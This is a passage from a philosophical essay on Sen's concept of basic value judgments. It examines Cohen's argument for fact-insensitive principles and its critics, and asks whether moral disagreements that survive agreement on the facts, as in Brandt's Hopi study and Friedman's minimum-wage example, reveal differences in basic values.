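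Thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, make this limit harder to draw. "Barbarous punishments are wrong" may seem true by definition, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether hanging is barbarous. Putnam follows the American philosopher W. V. Quine in denying that every statement can be sorted into truths of meaning and truths of fact, although he regards the sentence about bachelors as a clear case. So there may be judgments that nobody can show to be true by definition or not. But an opponent of Sen would need a clear case to prove a judgment basic by appealing to its meaning, and the clear cases are all trivial.

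People can also protect a judgment by writing conditions into it. Dutta and Pattanaik consider the principle that one social state is better than another if income is more equally distributed in it. If two people with incomes of 49 and 1,000 each had 50 instead, their incomes would be equal, but the poorer person would have gained 1 and the richer would have lost 950. Someone who does not think this is an improvement can add an exception for cases where the gains are very small and the losses enormous. Citing Sen, Dutta and Pattanaik explain that this exception is a large concession if such cases are common, but makes little difference to how the principle ranks social states if they are merely conceivable.

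Taken to its limit, this procedure seems to produce a basic judgment. Let W be a complete description of the world, including every fact that could matter, and suppose a woman judges that if W is true, the state should abolish the death penalty. If she later learns that part of W is false, she can keep her judgment, because it is only about what the state should do if W is true.

No human could formulate such a judgment, and it would be of little use to her anyway. To know what the state should do, she would have to know whether W is true, so the facts she put into the condition would matter as much to her decision as before. Her ordinary judgment that the state should abolish the death penalty would still be non-basic if one of those facts could overturn it.

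Even the judgment about W could not be shown to be basic. It could survive every discovery only if her view of W stayed the same however confident she was that W is true. This is a version of what Bradley called the rigidity of conditional preference, and it can fail. A woman who describes a world in which God exists and forbids executions might judge that world differently after losing her faith, although the description has not changed. Whether she would is a question about her psychology, so we would again have to rely on Sen's two tests.

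### What counts as a conceivable revision

Sen's definition refers to every "conceivable" revision of factual assumptions, but people disagree about what is conceivable. Suppose everyone who died came back to life the next morning, unharmed. Many people who now think that killing is never justifiable would probably take a milder view of it. If this supposition counts as conceivable, their judgment depends on the belief that death is permanent, and even Sen's example of a potentially basic judgment is non-basic for them. If we consider only revisions compatible with the laws of nature, the judgment may be basic.

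The limit can also affect judgments that seem safer. It is hard to conceive of discovering that suffering is not unpleasant, so "Suffering is bad in itself" seems safe from that discovery. But someone might come to believe that God treasures the suffering people accept for one another's sake, and conclude that some suffering is good in itself. Whether this revises a factual assumption depends on whether claims about what God treasures are factual.

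In practice, one can limit which factual changes to consider and call a judgment basic relative to that limit. For example, a legislator might want to know whether any finding that criminologists could plausibly make would change her constituents' opinion of the death penalty. Sen's claim that no judgment can be shown to be basic holds whenever the limit admits more possibilities than anyone could examine, as "conceivable" ordinarily does. It doesn't hold for a narrow enough question, such as one with only three possible findings, because one could check each finding and every combination.

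### Causes of revision and reasons for revision

In Sen's definition, "can make him revise" could refer to what would in fact happen to a person, or to what he would do if he responded rationally.

Suppose a man's opposition to the death penalty weakens when he learns that a colleague he detests campaigns against it. A new factual belief has changed his judgment, but he would be embarrassed to offer it as a reason. If every such effect made a judgment non-basic, almost every judgment would be non-basic, since some news would probably be terrible enough to make almost anyone stop caring about right and wrong. The distinction would then be of very little use in deciding which arguments are worth having.

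Stubborn people cause the opposite difficulty. Imagine a man who supports executions only because he thinks they deter murderers, comes to accept that they deter nobody, and goes on supporting them without being able to say why. If no other discovery would change his mind either, his judgment is basic on the reading that concerns whether he would in fact revise it. Yet he has a reason to give it up, and Sen's reply to Ayer depended on there being such a reason. Sen seems to have had reasons in mind, because he described a dispute about the monetary theory as "a legitimate reason against the value judgment" that rests on it.

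However, if only legitimate reasons count, somebody has to decide which ones are legitimate. Putnam argues that such decisions rely on values like coherence and simplicity, which are as much values as ethical ones are. Ayer could then object that we are already evaluating a person's reasoning when we call their judgment non-basic. One might avoid this by counting a revision only if the person making it would regard the new belief as a reason. That rules out the case of the detested colleague, but the stubborn man's judgment still counts as basic unless he admits that he has no reason left. No reading fits every case, so anyone who reports that a judgment is basic should say which reading they are using.

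### Mistaken predictions

Sen may have been too confident that some judgments can be shown to be non-basic. When people say what they would judge if the facts were different, they are making a prediction, which can be wrong. For example, a woman says that she would oppose the death penalty if it did not deter murderers. She then reads a convincing study that finds it does not, and notices that she still supports it because she thinks murderers deserve to die. Her earlier answer showed only that she believed her judgment was non-basic, and how reliable such beliefs are is an empirical question.

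Dutta and Pattanaik point to a related difference between their procedure and Popper's. Whether a scientific generalisation is false depends on the facts, but whether a consequence of someone's principle is acceptable is ultimately a matter of subjective judgment. A person who rejects a consequence today may accept it tomorrow, or may have rejected it only to please the questioner.

An actual change of mind is better evidence than a prediction, though it is not conclusive either. If the woman had read the study and turned against the death penalty, the cause might have been its findings or a photograph of a prisoner on its cover.

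Sen's defender can answer that one well-attested revision is enough to show that a judgment is non-basic. If a man repeatedly changes his mind when the evidence on deterrence changes, and each time gives that as his reason, only a determined sceptic would deny that his judgment depends on the evidence. No comparable set of observations would establish that a judgment is basic, because some possibilities would always remain untried. Sen's asymmetry therefore survives as a difference in how much evidence each conclusion requires.

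### Putnam, Blaug and Gasper on Sen's argument

Putnam reads Sen as having shown, in effect, that no value judgment can be verified to be basic. He adds that Sen, unlike the American pragmatist John Dewey, never quite rejected the doctrine that every rational system of values must contain basic judgments. The logical positivists had themselves criticized ethical statements as unverifiable. If they then declared that evidence could not settle a moral disagreement, they were relying on something they could not verify.

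This is a bigger problem for Ayer and Robbins than for the concept of a basic judgment. By Putnam's own account, the positivists accepted a statement as empirical if observation could verify or falsify it. One clear revision would falsify the claim that a judgment is basic, so the claim is meaningful by their standard. There could also still be basic judgments. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that some principles must hold independently of all facts, and such principles could exist even if nobody could prove which they were. Putnam draws a more modest practical conclusion, which seems right to me as a reading of Sen, that in any important disagreement about values it is risky to assume the facts are irrelevant.

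In *The Methodology of Economics* (1980), the economist Mark Blaug called basic judgments "pure" and non-basic ones "impure". He thought most judgments on social questions are impure, so people can debate them by arguing about facts. In his view, rational discussion ends only when we reach a pure value judgment, such as a strict pacifist's opposition to all wars. If Sen is right, we can never be certain that we have reached one.

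Blaug also overlooks arguments that do not depend on facts. Dutta and Pattanaik describe how a critic can derive a conclusion from several of a person's value judgments and show that it conflicts with others the person finds plausible. Their example of an inconsistent theory is the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In some cases, both a change and its reversal meet the criterion. Even an economist who held to it whatever the facts would have a reason to abandon it on logical grounds alone. Sen claimed less than Blaug did, saying only that there is no *factual* method of disputing a basic judgment.

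Des Gasper, who works on development policy, thinks Sen's early philosophical papers achieved something necessary but limited. In *From 'Hume's Law' to Problem- and Policy-Analysis for Human Development* (2008), he compares their result to a possibility theorem. In his view, they establish that we can reason about values, but we cannot learn how to do it from abstract discussion. This is a fair criticism of the two tests, because Sen recommends trying different factual assumptions but has no procedure for finding the ones likely to matter.

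One of Gasper's suggestions is to look for whatever people treat as normal and therefore as needing no proof. Gasper's working paper *Problem- and Policy-Analysis for Human Development* (2007) gives the example of the Jubilee 2000 campaign for debt relief, which drew attention to the assumption that poor countries must repay international debts before spending money on health and education, even when corrupt rulers had arranged the loans. Someone who says that debtors must always pay may never have considered who arranged the loans, so asking about this is more likely to uncover a relevant fact than asking questions at random.

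### The central values of a community

Identifying the fundamental values of a whole community is harder still. Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum discuss this in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions* (Nussbaum and Sen 1987), a paper for a United Nations research institute on how economic development affects traditional values. They observe that people value some things only as means to others, and that it can take probing analysis to discover which. Different traditions may also coexist in the same locality, and every culture changes. They conclude that determining a community's "basic" traditional values may be far from simple.

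By "basic" they mean something like central or deeply held, which differs from Sen's 1967 definition. A value can be central to a community even if its members would give it up on learning certain facts. Anyone applying the 1967 definition to a community would face the same obstacles, and would first have to decide whose changes of mind count. If new evidence would change the minds of half the villagers, the judgment is non-basic for them and may be basic for the rest.

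Nussbaum and Sen's main example is the belief that Indian culture is essentially mystical. A standard sourcebook describes a focus on the spiritual as the chief mark of Indian philosophy, and treats the atheistic and materialist schools as relatively minor. Nussbaum and Sen reply that a fourteenth-century survey of all the philosophies gave its entire first chapter to one of those schools, the Carvaka. They also mention Indian work on mathematics, grammar, medicine and statecraft. A conservationist who wants to protect India's central values from modern technology may therefore be protecting only the values that earlier scholars chose to emphasise.

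Nussbaum and Sen also distinguish two ways in which development can undermine a value. New machinery may make free, unroutined work hard to sustain while people still value it, and then they have plainly lost something. People may also stop valuing such work, and whether they have lost anything then depends partly on why they stopped. Nussbaum and Sen think that a reasoned rejection of old values because of new facts "must command respect". If weavers gave up their attachment to unroutined work after learning that irregular earnings had left their children malnourished, that attachment was non-basic, however central it had been to village life.

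## Must there be value judgments that depend on no facts?

The man in Sen's example who wants to limit the money supply because he fears inflation can fall back on a more fundamental judgment each time a critic refutes one of his factual beliefs. Sen hoped that this process would end in basic judgments, but he gave no argument that there must be any. G. A. Cohen argued for a closely related conclusion in "Facts and Principles", a 2003 article that became a chapter of his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). If Cohen is right, the man's reasons must eventually lead to a principle that he holds independently of any fact.

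### Cohen's argument

Cohen was arguing against the American philosopher John Rawls, who based his first principles of justice partly on general facts about psychology and economics. The political theorist David Miller (2013), in *Justice for Earthlings*, gives as one of these facts that people may need economic incentives to use their talents productively. Cohen thought Rawls had confused principles of justice with rules for regulating society. An income tax, for example, is a rule designed to produce certain effects. Before adopting it, legislators need to know what it will do, but they also need a view about which effects are worth having. Cohen argued that such views must ultimately rest on principles that do not depend on facts.

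By a principle, Cohen meant a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. By a fact, he meant any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. His argument has three premises, which Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
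2. The explanation includes a more ultimate principle, which a person could go on holding even if they denied the fact.
3. The series of more ultimate principles cannot go on for ever.

Cohen concluded that every principle that rests on a fact also rests on a principle that rests on no fact. He called this second kind of principle fact-insensitive.

One of his examples is a woman who thinks we should keep our promises because people can pursue their projects successfully only if others keep promises to them. Asked why that matters, she answers that we should help people to pursue their projects. She could still believe this if she found out that people can pursue their projects successfully even when others break promises to them. Her answer may depend on a different fact, for instance that people can be happy only if they pursue projects of their own. In that case, she needs a further principle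 to explain why this fact matters, such as that we should promote people's happiness.

Each step resembles the argument about deterrence, in which the factual premise supported the conclusion only together with a value premise. Cohen argues that we can also ask whether the value premise depends on a fact. If it does, that fact can support it only together with another value premise.

Ronzoni and Valentini emphasise in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism* that Cohen's conclusion is conditional. Cohen claimed that if facts support someone's principles, that person is also committed to a principle that no fact supports. He did not claim to have shown that any principle is true, and his conclusion applies to mistaken principles as much as to correct ones, provided that the person clearly understands what their principles are and why they hold them.

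Cohen relied on this proviso when he defended the third premise. He said that few people would believe that there are infinitely many principles of the relevant kind, and that someone who could never finish giving her reasons would not know why she held her principles. The second point shows only that a person with an endless series of reasons would fall outside the thesis, not that such a series is impossible.

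### Must a further principle explain why a fact matters?

Cohen challenged his opponents to produce a fact that supports a principle without the help of a more ultimate principle. Miller thinks the challenge is unfair, because in Cohen's examples a fact supports a principle only by helping to entail it, and there are other kinds of support. In what Miller calls evidential grounding, a fact makes a claim probable without entailing it. For example, a small bird with an orange breast and a white wing-bar, seen in an English garden, is very probably a chaffinch, although other birds fit the description. In presuppositional grounding, one claim has to be true for another to hold, but doesn't entail it. For example, only a woman can be entitled to enter the women's marathon, but she may have to meet other conditions too.

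Miller's main example of a fact that grounds a principle is the human capacity to make self-conscious choices about how to live. He thinks this capacity is why liberty is valuable in itself for humans but not for other animals, and that without it there would be no reason to propose a principle of liberty. A follower of Cohen might answer that there is a more ultimate principle, that any creature capable of self-conscious choice should be free. Miller replies that this only restates the connection in more general terms, so it would not help anyone who wondered what the capacity has to do with liberty. If Cohen counts such conditional principles as fact-insensitive, his thesis becomes trivial. *How Insensitive*, another critique of Cohen, also says that restating the support as "If F, then P" is trivial and explains nothing.

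This objection makes Cohen's conclusion less interesting but does not refute it. Imagine someone who comes to believe that human beings are no more capable of choice than cows. She gives up the demand for human liberty, but may still think that any creature who could choose ought to be free. This conditional judgment doesn't depend on whether human beings can choose, even if it explains nothing.

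Miller's explanation also seems to rely on more than a fact. He says that a cow cannot imagine being in another field, so keeping her in one field does not deprive her "in a morally relevant way". Someone could accept what he says about cows and still ask why it matters morally whether a creature can miss the alternatives. The natural answer is that it is bad to deny a creature a choice it could value, which looks like the kind of principle Cohen was asking for.

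Miller's other example comes from Hume, who thought that rules of property have a point only because goods are scarce and people's generosity is limited. In a golden age when the rivers flowed with wine and milk, nobody would need such rules. Miller thinks explaining this requires no further principle, such as one against letting people suffer. But a person who moved to Hume's golden age could keep the judgment that people should divide scarce goods fairly, even though she would have no occasion to apply it.

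Cohen replied that presuppositions are not grounds. Go (2023), in *Facts, principles, and global justice*, quotes his argument that a consideration that supports a principle and its opposite equally well is no reason for either. The principle that people should live as they choose and the principle that the state should choose for them both presuppose the human capacity for choice. So that capacity may explain why the question of liberty arises, but it doesn't favour either answer.

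Go adds that different facts may point to conflicting principles. Miller holds that states may control their borders because they need that control to meet their duties of social justice at home. The political theorist Joseph Carens holds that borders should generally be open because people's prospects in life would then be much more equal. Both could be right about the facts. Go argues that one needs a principle to decide which fact matters more. Go also points out that Miller's chaffinch example illustrates evidence for a factual claim rather than a moral one.

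Moral particularists, of whom the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of the view, would reject Cohen's second premise for another reason. They hold that a consideration that counts in favour of one action may count against another, so good moral reasoning does not need general principles. If a crowd will enjoy an event, that is usually a reason to hold it. But if the event is a public hanging, the crowd's enjoyment may make it worse. A particularist can explain this by describing the hanging, the prisoner and the crowd, and may deny that the explanation depends on any principle about enjoyment.

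Robinson, in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, accepts a more moderate version of this view, on which there are moral laws but most of them, if not all, hold only other things being equal. Such a law could still be one that no fact supports. Even a strict particularist will probably agree that if enjoyment makes this hanging worse, it would do the same to any other hanging exactly like it in every respect. This commits her to a judgment about all such cases, and perhaps no discovery would refute it. But nobody could state that judgment in full or recognise a case to which it applied, so it would be as useless as the one about a complete description of the world.

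### Are the last principles about justice or about reasoning?

Ronzoni and Valentini accept the form of Cohen's argument but ask what kind of principle comes last. They defend constructivism, the view that principles of justice are valid because a suitable procedure would select them, rather than because they match independent moral facts. Rawls's procedure was the original position, an imaginary meeting at which people choose principles for their society under conditions that make them free and equal. Cohen objected that something must justify the procedure, and that in Rawls's case it was the substantive moral principle that we should regard people as free and equal.

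Ronzoni and Valentini trace the justification differently. In their account, we should act on the principles that the procedure selects because the procedure is the best way to justify principles without assuming independent moral facts. We should not assume such facts because nobody has a compelling proof for or against them, and theorising of any kind should not start from assumptions beyond what one can plausibly claim to know. This last principle doesn't rest on a fact, but it concerns how to build a theory rather than how to treat people.

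To show how equality could follow from such a principle, Ronzoni and Valentini imagine three people who must agree on rules for living together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants to give ginger-haired people a larger share of social goods, and the third thinks that everyone is equal. None can prove the others wrong. If one proposes letting a dictator decide, the others have no reason to accept, since they have no grounds for thinking that the dictator knows better. Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that the equality of the parties is a requirement of rational justification and need not be a moral ideal.

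This reasoning seems to have a gap. The lack of proof shows that the advocate of hierarchy cannot claim to know that he is right, but not that he owes the others a justification they could accept. He might admit that he is guessing and impose his guess anyway, and a natural explanation of what is wrong with that appeals to the respect he owes them. Ronzoni and Valentini reply that imposing the guess would be irrational, because the others could also be right, but they admit that they have not fully explained how a methodological principle can generate principles of justice.

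Even if they could explain it, at least one value judgment would still depend on no facts. "One ought not to build theories on what one cannot claim to know" is a judgment about better and worse ways of thinking, and Putnam regards the values that guide inquiry as no less genuine than ethical ones. So this reply could defend constructivism against Cohen, but it is compatible with the view that reasons end in a principle that no fact supports.

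### Principles meant only for this world

In *Cohen to the Rescue!*, Pogge (2008) argues that a principle can be sensitive to facts internally or externally. It is internally sensitive if its content refers to facts. For example, "Courts should release anyone who did not commit the crime" refers to whether a prisoner is guilty, but no discovery about a particular prisoner would count against it. A principle is externally sensitive if it applies only when certain facts hold. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles that are internally sensitive.

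Go reports that Pogge also questions why our morality should have to cover every possible world. Someone could have firm views about justice among human beings and none about justice among creatures of a completely different kind. Cohen himself admitted that it is bewildering to ask which principles we would affirm for adults like us who lived for only twenty-four hours. Mandle takes this as a reason to begin with judgments about people as they are, since we are most confident about those, even if that means postponing the question of what justice is in general.

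This is sensible advice, but someone who limits a principle to the actual world may still be uncertain what that world is like. A woman who supports executions only in worlds where they deter murderers still has to find out whether she lives in one. If her principles don't cover worlds where executions deter nobody, they will give her no guidance when a convincing study finds that executions don't deter murderers. A person can safely leave out only possibilities they have no serious reason to consider, such as adults who live for a day.

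Pogge's question is thus mainly about the importance of Cohen's conclusion. So is another defence of Rawls, on which facts can help to defend a principle without being its grounds. Critics of utilitarianism sometimes object that it would allow slavery if the owners gained more than the slaves lost. A utilitarian may answer that slavery in fact causes far more misery than it prevents. She uses this fact to argue that her principle doesn't have this terrible consequence in the world as it is, not to explain why we should maximise welfare. A defender of Rawls could similarly use facts about incentives and institutions to answer objections to his principles, and could then accept Cohen's thesis.

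### Support without a bottom layer

In his third premise, Cohen assumes that reasons form a line that either stops or goes on forever. John Dewey rejected this picture and denied that a rational system of values needs basic judgments. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that we cannot judge an end properly without considering the means it requires and the consequences of achieving it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. After a fire accidentally roasts some pigs, people acquire a taste for pork and keep burning down houses to get it. Their behaviour is absurd because they value the pork without considering the loss of the houses.

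A follower of Cohen would ask why it matters that the fire destroys a house, and would expect an answer such as "People need shelter, and we should see that they have it." Dewey could accept the answer and then ask what providing shelter requires and what it leads to. He did not need an infinite list of principles, because he thought people evaluate an end when some difficulty makes it doubtful, and can stop when they have resolved the difficulty. They may stop at a judgment that would become doubtful in other circumstances, so the end of an inquiry is no evidence that it has reached a basic judgment. But Dewey's view still allows that some value might survive every later inquiry.

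Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another without resting on a foundation. Mandle argues that Cohen's idea of justification is too narrow because it seems to leave out reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. A reader who commented on Mandle's essay says he opposes slavery and believes in moral equality, and can explain each by the other. If reasons can run in a circle like this, a chain of reasons doesn't have to either stop or go on for ever.

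The philosopher Thomas Hurka answered, in the discussion below Mandle's essay, that this confuses how we discover a principle with what explains why it is true. We learn about gravity by watching things fall, but gravity explains why they fall. In the same way, the wrongness of slavery could be our best evidence for moral equality, while equality explains why slavery is wrong. If so, people could use reflective equilibrium to find out which principles are true, and Cohen could still be right about what those principles depend on. Mandle replied that he did not see how explaining why a moral principle is true could differ from justifying belief in it.

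The disagreement seems to depend on whether the truth of a value judgment consists in anything more than its place in a well-ordered set of beliefs. If it does, circular explanations look bad, because the principle of equality cannot make slavery wrong if the wrongness of slavery is what makes the principle true. Otherwise, nothing obvious prevents value judgments from supporting each other. Cohen wanted to stay neutral on the nature of moral truth, but it is hard to see how he could refute the coherentist without taking a side.

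*Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* develops the coherentist view to reject Cohen's conclusion directly. On this account, every moral principle belongs to a web of beliefs that includes factual ones. The principles we call fundamental are the most deeply embedded in the web, but they are also sensitive to facts. For example, someone's commitment to equality may be tied to so many beliefs about what people can feel, understand and do that no single discovery would shake it, although losing most of those beliefs would.

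If that is how people's values work, there may be no basic judgments at all. For each judgment a person holds, there might be a different change of factual belief that would lead them to give it up. The simple model with credences does not allow for this, because it assumes that a change in beliefs never alters how much better one option is than another in a given state. In Jeffrey's theory, by contrast, if every proposition can be made more specific, as Bolker assumed, there is no lowest level at which values stop depending on probabilities. The parallel with Cohen's argument is loose, since his series moves towards more general principles, while Jeffrey's averages are taken over more specific propositions. But Jeffrey's theory shows that a consistent set of values can be definite without having a bottom layer.

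### Existence and identification

If Cohen's argument succeeds despite these doubts, everyone who clearly understands their own principles, and has reasons for them, holds at least one that rests on no fact. They may not be able to tell which one it is, just as we can know that a village has an oldest inhabitant without knowing who that is. In the example about promises, Cohen said only that the principle of promoting happiness may rest on no fact. His thesis is therefore consistent with Sen's claim that nobody can demonstrate that a given judgment is basic.

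According to Go, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen cites people's opposition to the death penalty and to state torture as fact-insensitive reasoning that is both purely abstract and practical in its results. This is a fair answer to Miller, who thinks that political philosophy has to start from facts if it is to guide action. But an opponent of executions who mentions no facts may still be relying on some, for example that death is permanent or that murderers can change.

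Cohen's conclusion also concerns what a principle rests on, while Sen's definition concerns what would make a person revise a judgment. A man might believe that we should promote happiness without basing this on any fact. If he learns that the happiest people he knows are cruel, he may become disgusted with happiness and drop the principle, although he never relied on the belief that happy people are kind. His principle was fact-insensitive in Cohen's sense, but it would be non-basic in Sen's if every revision caused by a new belief counts. Conversely, a woman may believe in keeping promises because she thinks it helps people with their projects, and go on believing in it out of habit after learning that it does not.

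If we count only revisions the person would regard as reasonable, the two ideas are much closer. Someone who holds a principle independently of all facts will not normally see a new fact as a reason to abandon it. But Cohen's thesis still applies only to people who clearly understand why they hold their principles, and many people have never traced their reasons very far. The man who worries about the money supply may not have thought about why inflation is bad until a critic asks him. If he then says that people who have saved all their lives deserve a secure old age, he may have discovered a principle he held all along, or he may have just adopted one to answer the question.

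## Does a moral disagreement that survives agreement on the facts show a difference in basic values?

Suppose two sisters agree about how many murders capital punishment prevents, what it costs and how often courts convict the wrong person. One supports it and the other opposes it. They seem to have no facts left to dispute, so it is natural to conclude that their basic values differ. Sen's tests require asking a person to imagine different facts, but an observer can compare the sisters without doing that.

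In *Ethical Relativism* (1967), an encyclopedia entry, the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a disagreement fundamental if it would remain even if both sides agreed perfectly about the properties of the thing they were judging. He imagined a group that approves of children killing their parents at a certain stage of feebleness, and another that strongly disapproves. This disagreement need not be fundamental, because both groups may think that children should do whatever their parents' long-run welfare requires, and the first may believe that the killing secures the parent's welfare in an afterlife.

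Two people can disagree fundamentally even if neither's judgment is basic in Sen's sense. For example, if Ruth and Daniel both became certain that the death penalty deters murderers, she would support it and he would oppose it. Their disagreement would reflect a difference in values, although other discoveries could still change either's mind. If they instead became certain that executions deter nobody, both would oppose the penalty despite the same difference in values.

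### Brandt among the Hopi

Brandt studied the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona, in search of a fundamental moral disagreement, and discussed his findings in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) and *Ethical Theory* (1959). Many Hopi saw little wrong with some treatment of animals that he and other white Americans would have condemned. For example, children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds often died. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain the difference, such as that animals feel no pain or that an afterlife would make up for their suffering. He found none, and concluded that the two groups probably had different basic attitudes towards hurting animals.

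This is better evidence than a traveller's report that some distant people approve of something shocking, because Brandt looked for a factual explanation before concluding that the values differed. In 1967 he complained that most evidence for fundamental disagreement consisted of reports about what societies praise or condemn, with little information about how their members think of those acts.

Brandt also explained why better evidence is hard to get. An observer must first establish that both groups attribute the same properties to an act. Theft may not be the same act in societies with different systems of property, nor incest in societies that count relatives differently. The observer could describe an abstract case that excludes these differences, but Brandt thought informants would probably not grasp the question and would give unreliable answers. The observer must also show that the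 groups' judgments conflict. If a Navajo man feels no guilt about something an outsider considers wrong, it is unclear whether he thinks it permissible.

Brandt reported that by the 1960s social scientists believed that people everywhere disapprove of cruelty. That belief is compatible with his conclusion about the Hopi if people who all condemn cruelty can disagree about which acts are cruel. But "cruel" is a thick term, so it may be impossible to say whether that disagreement is about the act's properties or its value.

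### Are both sides judging the same act?

The German psychologist Karl Duncker had raised a more general doubt in 1939. According to Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, Duncker asked whether a practice means the same thing to the people who approve of it as to those who condemn it. If it does, their values differ. Duncker proposed instead that people who value an act differently also understand it differently, because they see it in different contexts.

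Duncker's example was lending at interest, which Robbins had treated as a possible conflict of ends. In biblical times people usually borrowed out of desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, people borrow to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to receive a share. Duncker concluded that people had come to value a different practice that involved the same transaction, and had not changed their valuation of usury.

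This account of interest on loans is plausible, but one case cannot show that all moral disagreements are like it. To test Duncker's thesis, we need a way to find out what an act means to people that doesn't rely on whether they approve of it. Otherwise we could infer a difference in meaning from every difference in valuation, and nothing would count against the thesis. For example, we could say that hurting a bird must mean something different to the Hopi simply because they judged it differently.

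Ragsdale applies Duncker's analysis to abortion. Opponents of abortion generally believe that the fetus is fully human, and supporters generally deny it. But both sides might accept everything an embryologist could tell them about a ten-week-old fetus and still disagree about whether it is "fully human". If so, they may be disagreeing partly about how people ought to treat it. In that case, the difference in meaning includes a difference in values, so it cannot explain that difference away.

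In the Rokeach Value Survey, respondents rank terms such as "equality" by how important they are to them. Ragsdale also asked respondents what the terms meant to them. The meanings tended to vary with the rankings, so someone who ranked equality first meant something very different by it from someone who ranked it last. This is some evidence for Duncker, but it doesn't establish whether the meaning or the ranking came first. A woman might rank equality low because she takes it to mean that everybody must live alike, or she might describe it that way because she already dislikes it.

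The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that fieldwork cannot rule out differences in how people understand an act. This seems correct if ruling them out requires proof, because there is always another belief to ask about, as with Sen's tests. But an anthropologist can show that a hidden difference is unlikely. Suppose we initially think that an unnoticed factual belief and a difference in values are equally likely to explain the Hopi case. Suppose also that Brandt had a 70% chance of discovering such a belief if there was one. Since he did not discover one, the probability that one explains the case falls from 50% to about 23%. If he had only a 20% chance of discovering it, the probability falls only to about 44%.

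Two other philosophers, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, defend the view that some moral disagreements are fundamental. One can hold this view without being certain about any particular case. If ten independent cases each had a 77% chance of being fundamental, it would be almost certain that at least one of them was.

### Friedman on the minimum wage

Economists have had a similar argument about disagreements within a single society. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published in 1953), Milton Friedman suggested that disinterested citizens in Western countries, especially the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. He thought economics could in principle eliminate such disagreements, unlike differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight".

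His main example was the minimum wage. He thought both its supporters and its opponents want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty by raising pay, without pushing enough people out of work or into worse jobs to cancel the gain. Opponents predict that these losses will outweigh the gains and increase poverty.

The word "counterbalancing" hides a value judgment about how many workers' raises make up for one worker's lost job. Suppose everyone agrees that a minimum wage would raise the pay of 100 workers by $2,000 a year each and cost five others their $20,000 jobs. The gains come to $200,000 and the losses to $100,000. Someone who counts every dollar equally will support the law. Someone who counts a dollar lost by a newly unemployed worker three times as heavily will put the losses at $300,000 and oppose it. Both want people to earn a living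 wage and think unemployment is bad. They disagree only about how much weight to give each, and better predictions would not settle that.

This is a difference in values even though the two people value the same things. It need not be a difference in basic values. The second person may give lost jobs so much weight because she believes that people who lose a job rarely find another. If she learned that most of them are back at work within a month, she might give the losses less weight.

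Friedman recognised that people who agreed about the economic consequences might still disagree about the law because of its political or social consequences. He also said that his claim about the sources of disagreement was itself factual and should be judged on the evidence. In support, he cited disputes over trade unions, price controls and tariffs, in which the two sides do make different predictions. But this does not show that the predictions cause the disagreement. Earlier in the essay, Friedman warned that both laymen and experts are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit strongly held values. A man who dislikes government interference for its own sake may therefore readily believe that minimum wages destroy jobs, and still oppose them if he learns that they don't. Friedman's restriction to "disinterested" citizens may exclude some people like this, but not those who have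 no personal stake and still believe what suits their principles.

His remark about fighting also goes too far. Gasper suggests that many economists have confused Hume's claim that facts alone do not entail values with the claim that values are matters of taste, about which people can only fight or agree to differ. Gasper calls the second claim "Hume's Second Law" and points out that it does not follow from the first. Two people who weigh lost jobs differently can still ask each other whether they give those losses the same weight when a factory closes as when a tariff ends.

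### Dasgupta's settled foundations

The economist Partha Dasgupta argued in *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005) that economists debating social policy speak and write as though they agree on values and differ only in their reading of the facts. He used the history of development economics as evidence. Some ethicists have concluded from this that modern economics is an ethical desert. Dasgupta replied that economists pay little attention to ethics because they settled the ethical foundations of their subject more than fifty years earlier. He thought these foundations were broad enough to include current ethical theories as special cases.

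The foundations Dasgupta meant were the work of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who represented judgments about society with a welfare function, a formula that ranks possible states of the economy. Hilary Putnam and the economist Vivian Walsh objected in *A Response to Dasgupta* (2007) that he had misread Putnam's position on how facts, theories and values are entangled. In a longer article, *Facts, Theories, Values and Destitution in the Works of Sir Partha Dasgupta* (2007), they argued that Bergson and Samuelson had been trying to give economists a way to avoid ethical commitments, not to give economics an ethical foundation.

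Economists can share a general framework without sharing the values they put into it, whatever Bergson and Samuelson intended. Suppose two economists both say that a society's welfare is the sum of each person's welfare multiplied by some weight. One gives everyone a weight of 1, while the other gives the poor a weight of 5. Even if they agree about the effects of a tax, they will often disagree about whether the government should introduce it. The broader the framework, the less we learn about someone's values from their accepting it.

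Dasgupta (2007), in *Reply to Putnam and Walsh*, restates the view he had set out to question, that people's political differences come from differences in their ethics. The entanglement of facts and values affects both that view and his own. For example, economists who agree that a household is destitute may already agree that its members lack things a person should have. If so, we cannot treat their agreement about destitution as purely factual and look for their values only elsewhere.

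### Measuring how much disagreement is left

Friedman thought evidence could test his claim, and researchers have recently designed surveys that bear on it. Noray, Noray and Zhu (2025), in *Political Polarization*, registered a study of whether Americans' policy disagreements come from their values or from their beliefs about what policies do. They planned a preliminary survey of 500 people and a main survey of 1,000, both with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Respondents say whether they agree with value statements connected to various policies, and predict how members of the other party will answer. The researchers then compare the parties' average rates of agreement. They also tell half of the main sample what members of the other party actually value, to see whether this makes people feel warmer towards them.

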